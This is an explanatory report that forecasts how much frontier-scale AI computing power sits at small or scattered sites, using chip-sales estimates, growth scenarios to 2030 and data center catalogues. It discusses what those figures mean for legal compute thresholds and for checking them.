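# Forecasting frontier-scale computing power at small and scattered sites, and what it means for compute thresholds

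## What compute thresholds measure and how training compute is counted

Training an AI model means running a very long series of multiplications and additions that adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. The computing power this takes is usually called "compute". Governments have begun to write compute thresholds into law. A developer whose training run or collection of chips exceeds the threshold takes on duties that smaller developers do not have. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold at 10^25 operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier models sets one at 10^26. In April 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) put the number of publicly available models at about 30 above 10^25 and two above 10^26.

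Compute thresholds are easiest to enforce when frontier training happens in a few very large data centers, which outsiders can find on satellite images. They are harder to enforce if developers can get the same computing power at small sites, or by linking many small sites. How far developers can do this can partly be calculated.

### The units

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication or addition. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. The similar abbreviation FLOP/s means FLOP per second and measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips.

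Halving the bits a chip uses to store each number roughly doubles its speed, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power. Common number formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

Because chips differ so much, analysts count them in units of one reference chip, the Nvidia H100, which was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. One H100-equivalent (H100e) is the H100's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives as 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second (FLOP/s). To convert another chip, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides that chip's 8-bit speed by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 comes out at about 2.3, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI uses 8-bit speed because it believes major labs now train in that format. Using another format would seldom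 change the ratios much. The unit is based on chip specifications, not measured performance, so two fleets with the same H100e total can perform differently.

No training run reaches a chip's peak speed, because chips wait for data to arrive from memory and some calculations cannot start until others finish. Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that a run achieves. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, gives a range of 20% to 60% for language models. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its model database, gives 30% to 50% for large runs, while Epoch AI assumes 15% to 35% in its March 2026 analysis of AI developers' spending. All three ranges include 30%, the value that *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) recommended for language models.

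### From chips to training compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers how to work out whether a model has crossed the AI Act's line. One of the accepted methods starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time in seconds

One H100e running for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 30% utilization performs 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.3 × 8.64 × 10^6 operations, or about 5.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Reaching a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in that time therefore takes about 2,000 H100e, and reaching 10^26 FLOP takes about 20,000. The 100-day duration is in line with practice, since Erben and colleagues put most state-of-the-art runs at two to four months.

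These chip counts move a good deal with the assumptions:

| Arithmetic, utilization and length of run | FLOP from one H100e | H100e needed for 10^25 FLOP | H100e needed for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, 30%, 100 days | 5.1 × 10^21 | 1,950 | 19,500 |
| 16-bit, 30%, 100 days | 2.6 × 10^21 | 3,900 | 39,000 |
| 8-bit, 15%, 100 days | 2.6 × 10^21 | 3,900 | 39,000 |
| 8-bit, 50%, 100 days | 8.5 × 10^21 | 1,170 | 11,700 |
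| 8-bit, 30%, 270 days | 1.4 × 10^22 | 720 | 7,200 |

With 16-bit arithmetic the chip runs at half its 8-bit speed, so the developer needs twice as many chips or twice as much time. Many real runs mix formats and will fall between the 8-bit and 16-bit rows. Under the guidelines, every operation adds the same amount to the legal count, whatever its precision, so a developer who moves from 16 bits to 8 can reach 10^25 FLOP in about half the time on the same chips.

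Longer runs, by contrast, reduce the number of chips needed. Epoch AI found from 38 models that training time for frontier language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. Chips and training methods keep improving, so beyond a certain run length a developer does better to wait and start later with better ones. Epoch AI's central estimate of that limit is 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months, and the frontier will reach it around 2027 if the trend continues. This reasoning applies to developers in a commercial race. Someone with no other way to get a large model, or with a reason to keep the cluster small, might accept a run that a leading lab would consider wasteful.

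Developers can also count the operations from the model's design. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, training a language model takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to adjust the parameters. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, this formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation by Erben and colleagues. Hardware-based and design-based estimates usually agree to within a factor of two. The hardware formula is more useful for forecasts about sites because it starts from the chips in a building.

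Which compute counts toward the total is partly a legal choice. As a general rule, the European Commission wants developers to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and it accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. If a developer has a model write 100 training examples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, unless the resulting data are publicly accessible. Compute for safety tests and for failed experiments whose results the developer discards does not count. When a developer uses a larger "parent" model to teach a smaller one, the compute that went into the parent does not count toward the smaller model's total.

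The formula does not depend on where the chips are. If a developer uses different numbers of chips at different times, the developer calculates the compute for each period and adds up the results, according to the guidelines. If a developer trains several copies of a model and then averages their parameters, the compute used to train the copies counts toward the combined model. Spreading a run over ten buildings therefore does not lower its legal total, though it may make the total much harder for anyone else to check.

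### Rules on training runs and rules on hardware

A training threshold applies once the compute used to train a model passes a set number of FLOP, such as the AI Act's 10^25. A hardware threshold applies once a cluster passes a set speed, chip count or memory size, whatever the owner does with it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a hardware threshold in a draft treaty that would ban clusters above 16 H100-equivalents (H100e) outside monitored facilities. It defines the H100e by the H100 chip's 16-bit speed, 989 trillion operations per second. The same chip has a different speed in other number formats.

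The same formula connects these two kinds of rule. A limit on speed also limits totals in practice, because a large run on a small cluster takes too long to be worth starting. At 30% utilization in 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100e would need about 33 years to perform 10^25 operations. The limit on totals holds only if each small cluster works alone. A developer who linked a thousand such clusters would have 16,000 H100e and could finish the same run in about 12 days, before accounting for any loss from the slow connections between them.

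Lawmakers care about what a model can do, but Erben and colleagues give four reasons to base thresholds on training compute. First, models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. Second, a developer can estimate compute before training begins and knows it before release, so duties can start before anyone outside the company uses the model. Third, compute tracks cost, which keeps the burden on companies with large budgets. Fourth, outsiders such as cloud providers can check a developer's figure without seeing the model's design or data. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), add that developers already have a strong incentive to estimate compute in advance, since a large run ties up tens of thousands of chips and they have to budget for it.

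The link to capability is the weakest of these. Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of capability with less compute each year, and some gains now come from computing done after the main training phase, including while the model is answering a question. Erben and colleagues still consider compute the best measure available before release, but they would use it only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny, and would revise the threshold regularly. Outside checks also have a weakness, because a cloud provider can confirm the size of a run on its own machines but sees much less if it hosts only a tenth of the run.

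### One site, several sites, many owners

A site here means one or more nearby buildings that hold AI chips under one owner or operator. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that the buildings are less than 10 km apart, so a campus of several halls counts as one site. A developer can train a model away from the giant sites in three ways.

The simplest approach is to use one small site alone. All the chips sit on a fast local network, and training works as it does in a large data center, only more slowly. The limits are the number of chips in the building and how long the developer is willing to keep training.

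The other routes use several sites at once, and policy writing often treats them as the same thing. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) proposes separate names for them. In distributed training, one organization trains a model across several distant sites and coordinates the whole process. Engineers once used "distributed" for any training on more than one chip, but every frontier model now meets that description. In decentralized training, members of a community contribute their own machines over the internet, with no central coordinator. The paper's example of distributed training is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained across several data centers. Its example of decentralized training is INTELLECT-1, which the startup Prime Intellect and outside contributors trained on chips on different continents. Its example of ordinary centralized training is Grok 3, which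 xAI trained in one place.

Kryś and colleagues reported in July 2025 that no training project had yet worked entirely without central coordination. It is therefore more practical to distinguish distributed from decentralized training by ownership. Distributed training uses sites that one operator controls, while decentralized training uses machines that belong to many independent owners. Both rely on methods that let groups of chips exchange data less often, up to 500 times less often in some algorithms. A regulator can contact or fine the company behind a distributed run, but there may be nobody with the power to stop a decentralized one. However, a large company can buy fiber-optic links and identical chips for all its sites, while a volunteer project has to use whatever connections and machines its participants have.

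### How small is small

Three cut-offs are useful, and they lie far apart.

The lowest threshold is 16 H100e, the limit in the draft treaty. Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and fit into two ordinary servers. Hobby equipment is not far below this limit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) equates the computing power of 100 high-end gaming cards with that of 33 H100s, so about 48 such cards would reach the limit.

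A cluster of 1,000 H100e is substantial but not conspicuous. It draws about 1 MW, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify international AI agreements. Thousands of data centers around the world may draw as much for ordinary purposes. A power company would certainly notice a 10 MW load, but even that load would not by itself show that the customer is running AI chips.

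The upper cut-off is about 30 MW, and "small site" without further detail means a site of at most this size. The computing power such a site can hold depends on its chips. In the fleets that Epoch AI analyzed, 1 MW of power for computing equipment supports about 750 H100e with Amazon's Trainium2 chips and about 1,010 with Google's recent TPUs, so a 30 MW site holds roughly 23,000 to 30,000 H100e. Filled entirely with Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, it would hold about 36,000 H100e, so a cut-off in megawatts allows more computing power with each generation of chips.

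Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest site that Epoch AI tracks, draws 1,246 MW and holds about 1.5 million H100e, some 50 to 65 times as much computing power as a 30 MW site with Amazon's or Google's chips. A site at the top of the small range still has more than the 20,000 or so H100e that, by the arithmetic above, would reach a 10^26 FLOP threshold in 100 days. How much training compute could come from outside the few giant sites, and when does that matter for a rule?

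## How fast the world's supply of AI chips is growing

A forecast of computing power at small sites starts from the world's total supply of AI chips, because that total limits how many chips those sites can hold. Chip companies do not consistently disclose their sales. Most publicly available figures come from Epoch AI, which estimates sales separately for each company that designs AI chips.

### Counting the chips

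Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a different procedure for each chip designer because each company discloses different information. For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch AI starts with the company's reported revenue from AI computing products, which was about $102 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025. It splits this revenue among chip models using executives' remarks to investors, then divides each part by an estimated average price. It estimates that the H100 and the slightly newer H200 sold for an average of about $28,000 in 2024.

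Shipment figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provide a check on Epoch AI's model. Huang said that by October 2025 Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100's generation) and 3 million Blackwell chips (the next generation), excluding sales to China. The model estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Since a Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100e, the model's estimate of total computing power is roughly 7% below the total from Huang's figures.

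Other designers' chips are harder to count. Google's main partner for its TPU chips is Broadcom, which reports its AI revenue but not how many TPUs it delivers. Epoch AI therefore estimates Google's share of that revenue and divides it by a price per chip calculated from manufacturing costs and Broadcom's profit margin. Amazon disclosed in February 2026 that it had more than 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips. For China's Huawei, Epoch AI relies on outside estimates, which range from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips for 2025.

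Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals for one chip model in one quarter run from about two-thirds of the estimate to 1.5 times it. Revisions are sometimes larger. Before Amazon's disclosure, Epoch AI had estimated that there were about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, based largely on the size of two Amazon data centers. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records the correction in March 2026. Two months earlier, new assumptions had raised the estimated computing power of Google's chips by 36%.

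Missing data affects the world total proportionally less than it affects the figures that make it up. The missing 1.1 million Trainium2 chips amount to about 0.7 million H100e, less than 4% of the total sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI also leaves out several smaller chip families, including Microsoft's and Meta's own designs. It thinks these families make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

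### The stock in 2025 and 2026

By the end of 2025, companies had sold AI chips totaling about 20 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Fewer were running, because chips take time to deliver and install. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. But Nvidia may record a sale before the cloud company has received the chips. About 16 million H100e were operating at the end of 2025 if the whole delay from sale to operation is one quarter, or about 12 million if it is two.

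The stock for 2026 has to be estimated from growth rates. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* lists sales for the fourth quarter of 2025 that add up to about 4.5 million H100e. If quarterly sales have since grown by a factor of 2.5 a year, the rate Epoch AI reports since 2024, companies would have sold another 22 million H100e in the first nine months of 2026, bringing the total stock to about 42 million by the end of September.

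Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a page of recent findings, includes a November 2026 analysis in which computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year. If that year ended in September, the 16 million H100e sold by September 2025 had grown to about 42 million, matching the earlier figure. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both growth rates come from Epoch AI's sales estimates.

Broadcom's deliveries are a partial check on the growth rate of 2.5 times a year. It shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with a combined computing power of 2 million H100e, twice that of the quarter before. Google's chips made up 22% of the sales on Voronoi's list. If that share held in the third quarter, sales of all AI chips would have been about 9.3 million H100e, close to the 9.0 million expected at that growth rate.

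With an installation delay of one or two quarters, 26 to 33 million of the 42 million H100e were operating in September 2026.

### Growth of sales and growth of the stock

Epoch AI has published two growth rates for the supply of AI chips, which differ mainly because they cover different periods. The higher one is 3.3 times a year since 2022, a doubling every 7 months, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1 times. The lower one, from October 2026, is 2.5 times a year since 2024, a doubling every 9 months. The longer period includes 2023, when quarterly additions grew about sixfold as Nvidia began to sell the H100 in volume. Epoch AI describes the higher rate as growth in total computing capacity and the lower as growth in quarterly additions, but it fitted both to quarterly sales.

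Sales and stock do not have to grow at the same speed, but they converge. If sales grow by a constant factor *g* every quarter, the stock approaches

stock = latest quarter's sales × *g* / (*g* − 1)

and from then on it grows as fast as sales. At 2.5 times a year, *g* is about 1.26 and the stock settles at 4.9 times the latest quarter's sales. At the end of 2025 it was only about 4.4 times as large, since sales had grown faster in earlier years. The stock will therefore outpace sales for a while, growing by about 2.65 times in 2026 and 2.56 times in 2027 even if sales grow at a steady 2.5.

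The choice of growth rate matters more the further ahead the forecast looks. The stock was 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. If it grows 3.3 times a year, it will reach about 220 million by the end of 2027 and 7.8 billion by the end of 2030. If sales grow 2.5 times a year instead, the stock will reach about 135 million by the end of 2027 and 2.1 billion by the end of 2030. The lower rate is the better guide, because the surge of 2023 started from a very small market and cannot happen again on the same scale.

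Sales growth may already be falling below 2.5. Epoch AI sees some signs of a slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no revenue from its next generation, Rubin, by the end of its July 2026 quarter.

### More chips and better chips

Computing power can grow because companies make more chips or because each chip is faster. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the number of chips in leading AI systems and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2025. Together, these increased the systems' computing power about 2.5-fold a year.

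Over shorter periods the balance swings widely. Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia, as they stood in January 2026, give the following totals:

| Nvidia's sales | Chips | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2023 | 400,000 | 343,000 | 0.86 |
| Third quarter of 2024 | 1,066,000 | 832,000 | 0.78 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 1,032,000 | 2,373,000 | 2.30 |

In the first of these years, all the growth came from selling more chips. The average chip became a little weaker because Nvidia began selling the H20, a slowed-down chip for China. In the second year, Nvidia sold slightly fewer chips, but their combined computing power nearly tripled as Blackwell replaced Hopper. Across all the designers that Epoch AI tracked, the number of chips grew by a factor of about 1.2 in the second year, and the computing power per chip by a factor of about 2.4.

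Google has since gone through a similar change. Broadcom shipped 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, only slightly more than Epoch AI's January estimate for the same quarter of 2025, but they had about 2.5 times the computing power. An inspector who counted chips or crates would have missed almost all of this growth.

In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity for agentic inference, which means running a finished model on long tasks with many steps, had grown 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing power had grown 2.6 times. Agentic inference depends heavily on how fast chips can read their memory and exchange data, and Epoch AI's index takes both into account. Training thresholds count arithmetic operations, so the 2.6 figure applies to them. But developers also run models during training, for instance to generate examples, and that part of a training run may speed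 up by more than the H100e totals suggest.

### What limits growth

Supply, not demand, is limiting chip sales. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for AI models' output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

Every advanced AI chip needs three inputs: a logic die, which does the calculations; high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds it data; and advanced packaging, which joins the two. All three have been in tight supply since 2023, according to Epoch AI, but AI companies have much more room to expand their use of logic than of the other two. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's HBM and advanced packaging in 2025, measured by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic production. They can get more logic by outbidding makers of phones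 and laptops, but they already buy nearly all the HBM and advanced packaging, so growth in those has to come from new factories or higher output from existing ones.

Electricity is another constraint. In January 2026 the chips that Epoch AI tracks would have drawn over 10 gigawatts (GW) at full load, about twice the average consumption of New York City, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. A whole data center draws roughly twice as much as its chips. By July, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the total in the tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State. Better chips use less electricity for the same computing power. OpenAI tripled its data center power in both 2024 and 2025 and got about four times the computing power each year, so each H100e needed about a quarter less electricity. If efficiency keeps improving at that rate, computing power that grows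 2.5 times a year still requires almost twice as much electricity every year.

Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI chips and data centers will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has grown by about 70% a year, and chips give about 30% more performance per dollar each year. Multiplied together, these rates imply that purchased computing power grows about 2.2 times a year. Epoch AI's own range is 2 to 3 times.

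Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, which together own 71% of the world's AI computing power, cannot fund this growth from their own income for much longer. Their capital spending was on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Outside lenders are filling part of the gap. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has partnered with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to enable more than 20 GW of computing infrastructure for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. The first $35 billion covers 1 GW, and at the same price 20 GW would cost $700 billion.

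Orders already in place make a sharp slowdown in 2027 unlikely. In MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, lists commitments that include 5 GW of TPUs for Anthropic beginning in 2027, 1.3 GW for OpenAI in 2027, and 3 GW for Meta through the end of 2028. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026) puts Broadcom's AI chip revenue at $16.7 billion in its third quarter of 2026, 3.2 times as much as a year earlier. If revenue doubled in 2027, it would be growing more slowly, but with better chips it would still mean about 2.6 times as much computing power.

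### Retirement and resale

Epoch AI's totals include every chip sold since its records began, even those that have since broken down or been switched off. Epoch AI thinks chips likely last three to six years. While sales grow quickly, retirements barely affect the total. At growth of 2.5 times a year, chips more than four years old make up under 3% of the stock, and chips more than three years old make up about 6%.

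Developers have also kept using older generations of chips to train frontier models for roughly four years, according to IFP, a US think tank. As of December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful clusters with public documentation ran mainly on Hopper chips, though the newer Blackwell chips already accounted for more computing power worldwide. In Epoch AI's data on Nvidia since 2019, a generation and its predecessors together made up at least half of Nvidia's total computing power until about four years after that generation came out.

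A small share of the world's AI chips can be far more than is needed to reach a legal compute threshold. In Epoch AI's table, Nvidia's and Google's sales in 2022 and 2023 total about 1.6 million H100e. That is less than 4% of the stock in September 2026, but 80 times the roughly 20,000 H100e needed to reach 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

If owners sell chips after about four years, the second-hand market will grow as new sales did four years earlier. The roughly 5 million H100e sold in 2024 would come up for resale in 2028, and the 13 million H100e sold in 2025 would follow in 2029. Buyers could include companies and groups that Nvidia or Google would never supply directly. Higher rental prices discourage resale, though, because owners who can still rent out old chips at a good price have little reason to sell them. A glut of new chips would encourage resale, as would an electricity shortage that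 made owners replace old chips with more efficient ones.

### The AI 2027 forecast so far

The best-known public forecast of the chip stock accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, the stock grows by a factor of 2.25 each year and reaches 100 million H100e by the end of 2027. Working back at that rate gives 20 million at the end of 2025, which matches Epoch AI's later estimate.

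Since then the stock has grown somewhat faster than forecast. The forecast put it at 36 million H100e in September 2026, about 15% below the 42 million estimated above. If sales keep growing at 2.5 times a year, the total sold will pass 100 million in the third quarter of 2027. About 107 million H100e would then be running at the end of that year if installation takes one quarter, or about 85 million if it takes two. The forecast has held up well, given that many people would have considered its growth rate of 2.25 times a year aggressive. It does not address whether the same growth can continue after 2027.

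### Three paths to 2030

All three paths below start from an estimate of about 53 million H100e sold by the end of 2026, 33 million of them during that year. In all three, chips keep giving 30% more computing power per dollar each year. The paths differ in how much the world spends on AI chips and data centers after 2026, starting from about $1 trillion a year.

| Path | Spending after 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 | End of 2030 |
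|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Stays level | 96 million | 150 million | 220 million | 320 million |
| Middle | Grows by a third a year | 110 million | 210 million | 380 million | 670 million |
| High | Grows by 1.9 times a year | 135 million | 340 million | 860 million | 2.1 billion |

In the low path, the industry has reached the limit of what investors will pay for, but sales still grow by 30% a year because the chips improve.

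The middle path takes its growth rate from a forecast by the market research firm IDC, which the *New York Times* reported and *Weekly*, a chip industry newsletter, repeated. IDC expects spending on AI infrastructure to rise from $318 billion in 2025 to over $1 trillion in 2029, or by about a third a year. We use only the rate because IDC's dollar figures are well below Epoch AI's. On this path, annual spending reaches about $3 trillion in 2030. If the electricity needed per H100e keeps falling by a quarter each year, the stock would then draw about eight times as much power as at the end of 2025.

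The high path continues the sales trend since 2024. By 2030 it would require spending almost $14 trillion a year, more than a tenth of current world output, and about 25 times as much electricity as at the end of 2025. Epoch AI argues that quadrupling computing power every year would soon be affordable only if AI greatly sped up economic growth. Growth of 2.5 times a year would face the same problem a few years later.

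Based on existing orders, the supply of AI chips in 2027 will probably be between the middle and high paths. After that, the middle path is the safer assumption unless AI raises economic output enough to pay for its own expansion.

The figures count all chips sold, including those not yet installed and those that have stopped working. If installation takes one quarter, 8% of the stock would not yet be running at the end of 2030 on the low path, and 20% on the high path. If every chip stopped working after four years, by contrast, the low path would lose 17% of its 2030 total and the high path less than 3%.

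Growth could be slower than on the low path, because spending could fall. Even if spending halved in 2027 and stayed at that level, companies would have sold about 185 million H100e by the end of 2030, three and a half times as many as by the end of 2026.

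## How AI chips are spread across sites and owners

About 30 million H100e of AI chips were running in September 2026, and nobody has published a full list of the buildings that hold them. The best catalogue, from Epoch AI, covers a little under half of the world's AI computing power and favors the largest sites. The rest could be in uncatalogued large sites or in hundreds or thousands of small ones. Small sites (up to 30 MW) probably hold about 5% to 35% of the total.

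### How researchers find data centers

Epoch AI's researchers first learn of most sites from company announcements, news reports, commercial databases or social media, then look for them on satellite images. Unlike warehouses, AI data centers have rows of cooling units with fans, a line of backup generators and an electrical substation. Sometimes the search for one site leads to another. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center, the researchers came across Amazon and Microsoft sites.

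The cooling equipment also gives a rough measure of size, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat:

IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity available to computing equipment alone. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each. Their model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. They convert megawatts to H100e by dividing the IT power by the electricity each chip and its supporting equipment need. If they don't know which chips a site uses, they infer the type from what the owner was buying one quarter earlier.

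Permits and company statements help check estimates of a data center's power. Backup generators pollute the air, so data centers normally need an air quality permit that lists them. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave between 139 and 190 MW per building, and analysts settled on 147 MW. According to Epoch AI, an estimate of IT power falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Larger errors happen when analysts misidentify equipment. They first estimated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, far too much for its size, because they mistook its air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

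These methods work best for big sites. News outlets rarely report on a 10 MW project, and its chips may occupy a few rooms of an ordinary commercial data center. Some larger buildings are also hard to assess. Amazon's standard design, which can hold tens of thousands of AI chips in one building, has no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI warns that many sites under 100 MW could be missing from its catalogue and together could provide a significant amount of computing power.

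### The sizes of the known sites

In late November 2026 the catalogue listed 99 sites with a combined IT power of 15.7 GW, an average of almost 160 MW. Epoch AI estimates that the largest were Colossus 2 with 1.475 million H100e, Stargate Abilene with 1.02 million, Amazon's New Carlisle site with 818,000, Meta's Prometheus with 770,000 and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta with 769,000. Together these five held about an eighth of the world's operating AI chips, assuming chips take three months to install.

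A site-by-site dataset that Epoch AI published in June 2026 gives a fuller picture of the distribution. By the end of May, 37 of its sites had chips in operation:

| Size of site | Sites | Combined H100e | Share of the 37 sites' total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 300,000 H100e | 7 | 3.65 million | 50% |
| 100,000 to 300,000 | 15 | 2.65 million | 36% |
| 50,000 to 100,000 | 10 | 0.76 million | 10% |
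| Under 50,000 | 5 | 0.21 million | 3% |

The smallest of the 37, in Sines, Portugal, had about 32,000 H100e. It would count as a small site only if it used very efficient chips, since 30 MW holds roughly 23,000 to 36,000 H100e. The catalogue has since added at least one clearly small site. Globaia's *datacenter buildout*, which republishes the catalogue's entries, shows a single building with 17 MW and 11,470 H100e. Even a 30 MW site costs about $1.1 billion at the $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power that Epoch AI assumes.

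Some sites are small only temporarily. In early November 2025, four of the 37 sites had no more than about 20,000 H100e each: CoreWeave's in Denton, Texas; Google's in Pryor, Oklahoma; Fluidstack's Lake Mariner; and Microsoft's SAT14. Seven months later, each had between 45,000 and 310,000. A count of small sites on any day therefore includes the first phases of large ones, which already have the land and often the grid connection to grow.

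The table provides little information about how many small sites exist, because the researchers looked for large ones first. An older Epoch AI database of GPU clusters has the same limitation. It covers over 500 systems, each with at least 1% of the leading system's performance when it opened, but captured only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity between 2019 and 2025. A 1% cutoff based on Colossus 2 today would exclude every site below about 15,000 H100e, which is at least half of the small range.

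### What the catalogue leaves out

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its catalogue, then at 86 sites, covered 44% of the world's AI computing power. By December 3 it had raised the estimate to 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Part of the uncertainty is in the world total. At 1,000 H100 equivalents per megawatt, the 15.7 GW in the catalogue in late November correspond to about 16 million H100 equivalents. That is roughly 40% of the world's operating stock if chips take one quarter to install and 50% if they take two.

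The missing 56% in September, or 54% in December, does not measure the share of small sites, because the catalogue has left out large sites before. It began in November 2025 with 13 large American sites and about 15% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Much of the other 85% turned out to be at large sites. The June 2026 dataset lists 27 sites that already had chips running when the first version came out, so that version had missed at least 14 of them. Most of the 27 were well above 30 MW.

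The catalogue can miss a lot of large-scale capacity, as Google's chips show. Epoch AI estimates that Google had about 4 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025. Five months later, the June dataset listed only about 1.6 million at 13 Google sites, so at least 2.4 million must have been somewhere else. Google is unlikely to keep most of them in small facilities, given that its 13 known sites ranged from 47,000 to 310,000 H100e.

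The catalogue's rules also exclude data centers that opened before 2024, with some exceptions. Chips from before 2024 make up only a few percent of today's stock, but owners may have installed newer ones in the same buildings.

Many of the missing large sites are probably in China. The June dataset had only one Chinese site, Alibaba's in Zhangbei. In November the researchers added a detailed study of a second, a campus in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the campus at 81,000 H100e and 170 MW. The researchers used the colored smudges that moving fans leave on satellite images as part of their evidence that the buildings were running. The site had doubled in size between May and August 2026. It needs about twice as much electricity per H100e as the large American sites, so a 30 MW site with the same Huawei chips would hold only about 14,000 H100e.

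Estimates of each country's share of computing power have the same bias as the catalogues they are based on. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* used the GPU clusters database and put the United States at 77.6% of computing power and China at 10.8%, among 482 systems with known locations. Chinese owners have disclosed less in recent years, so China's true share may be higher. *Compute Forecast*, from the scenario website Europe 2031, puts Europe at about 5% but doesn't give enough detail to check the figure.

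### Bounds on the small-site share

Documented sites put the lower bound on small sites' share of the world's AI computing power close to zero. The only operating site in the June dataset that might qualify as small held about 0.1%. The upper bound is 54%, which assumes that every uncatalogued chip is at a small site. That upper bound ranges from 21% to 70% across the interval for the dataset's coverage.

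Ownership helps narrow this range. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the world's AI computing power, and they owned 76% of the computing power at the 37 sites in the table above. If both proportions still hold, these five companies own about 35 percentage points of the catalogue's 46%, and everyone else owns 11. Outside the catalogue, the five would then own another 36 points and all other owners 18.

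The next step requires judgment, because nobody has measured how much of this uncatalogued computing power is at small sites:

| Case | Small-site share of the five companies' uncatalogued chips | Small-site share of other owners' uncatalogued chips | Small-site share of world total | H100e, out of 30 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 20% | 5% | 1.6 million |
| Middle | 15% | 50% | 14% | 4.3 million |
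| High | 50% | 100% | 36% | 11 million |

The five companies get lower percentages because they buy chips in very large numbers and can fill large buildings. Each of their 26 operating sites in the June dataset had at least about 45,000 H100e. The other owners include regional cloud companies, universities, governments and ordinary businesses, and many of them need only a few hundred or a few thousand chips. This group also includes Chinese technology companies with large campuses, so the middle case puts only half of the group's uncatalogued chips at small sites.

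Even the low case slightly exceeds Colossus 2's computing power. The middle case would fill at least 140 sites of 30 MW each, and many more if most sites are much smaller.

The five companies know the size of each of their sites. Reporting it, either voluntarily or because a government required it, would show where about 71% of the world's AI computing power is. Server makers and chip sellers could report locations for other customers, since they know where they ship. Without such disclosures, the best option is probably a complete count of sites in one region, down to those of a few megawatts, using power company records as well as satellite images. This would show how many small sites exist for every large one. The United States and China would need separate counts because their chips and building habits differ.

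Ownership data alone cannot show how AI chips are spread across sites. Epoch AI assigns chips to companies, not places, and an American company may build its data centers abroad. The data also leave out chips smuggled into China despite US export controls. These chips may be more likely than others to end up at small sites, where fewer people notice them.

### The growth of the largest sites

The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024 (3.3 times a year). The record for electrical power has doubled every ten months, so most of the growth in computing power came from larger sites and the rest from better chips.

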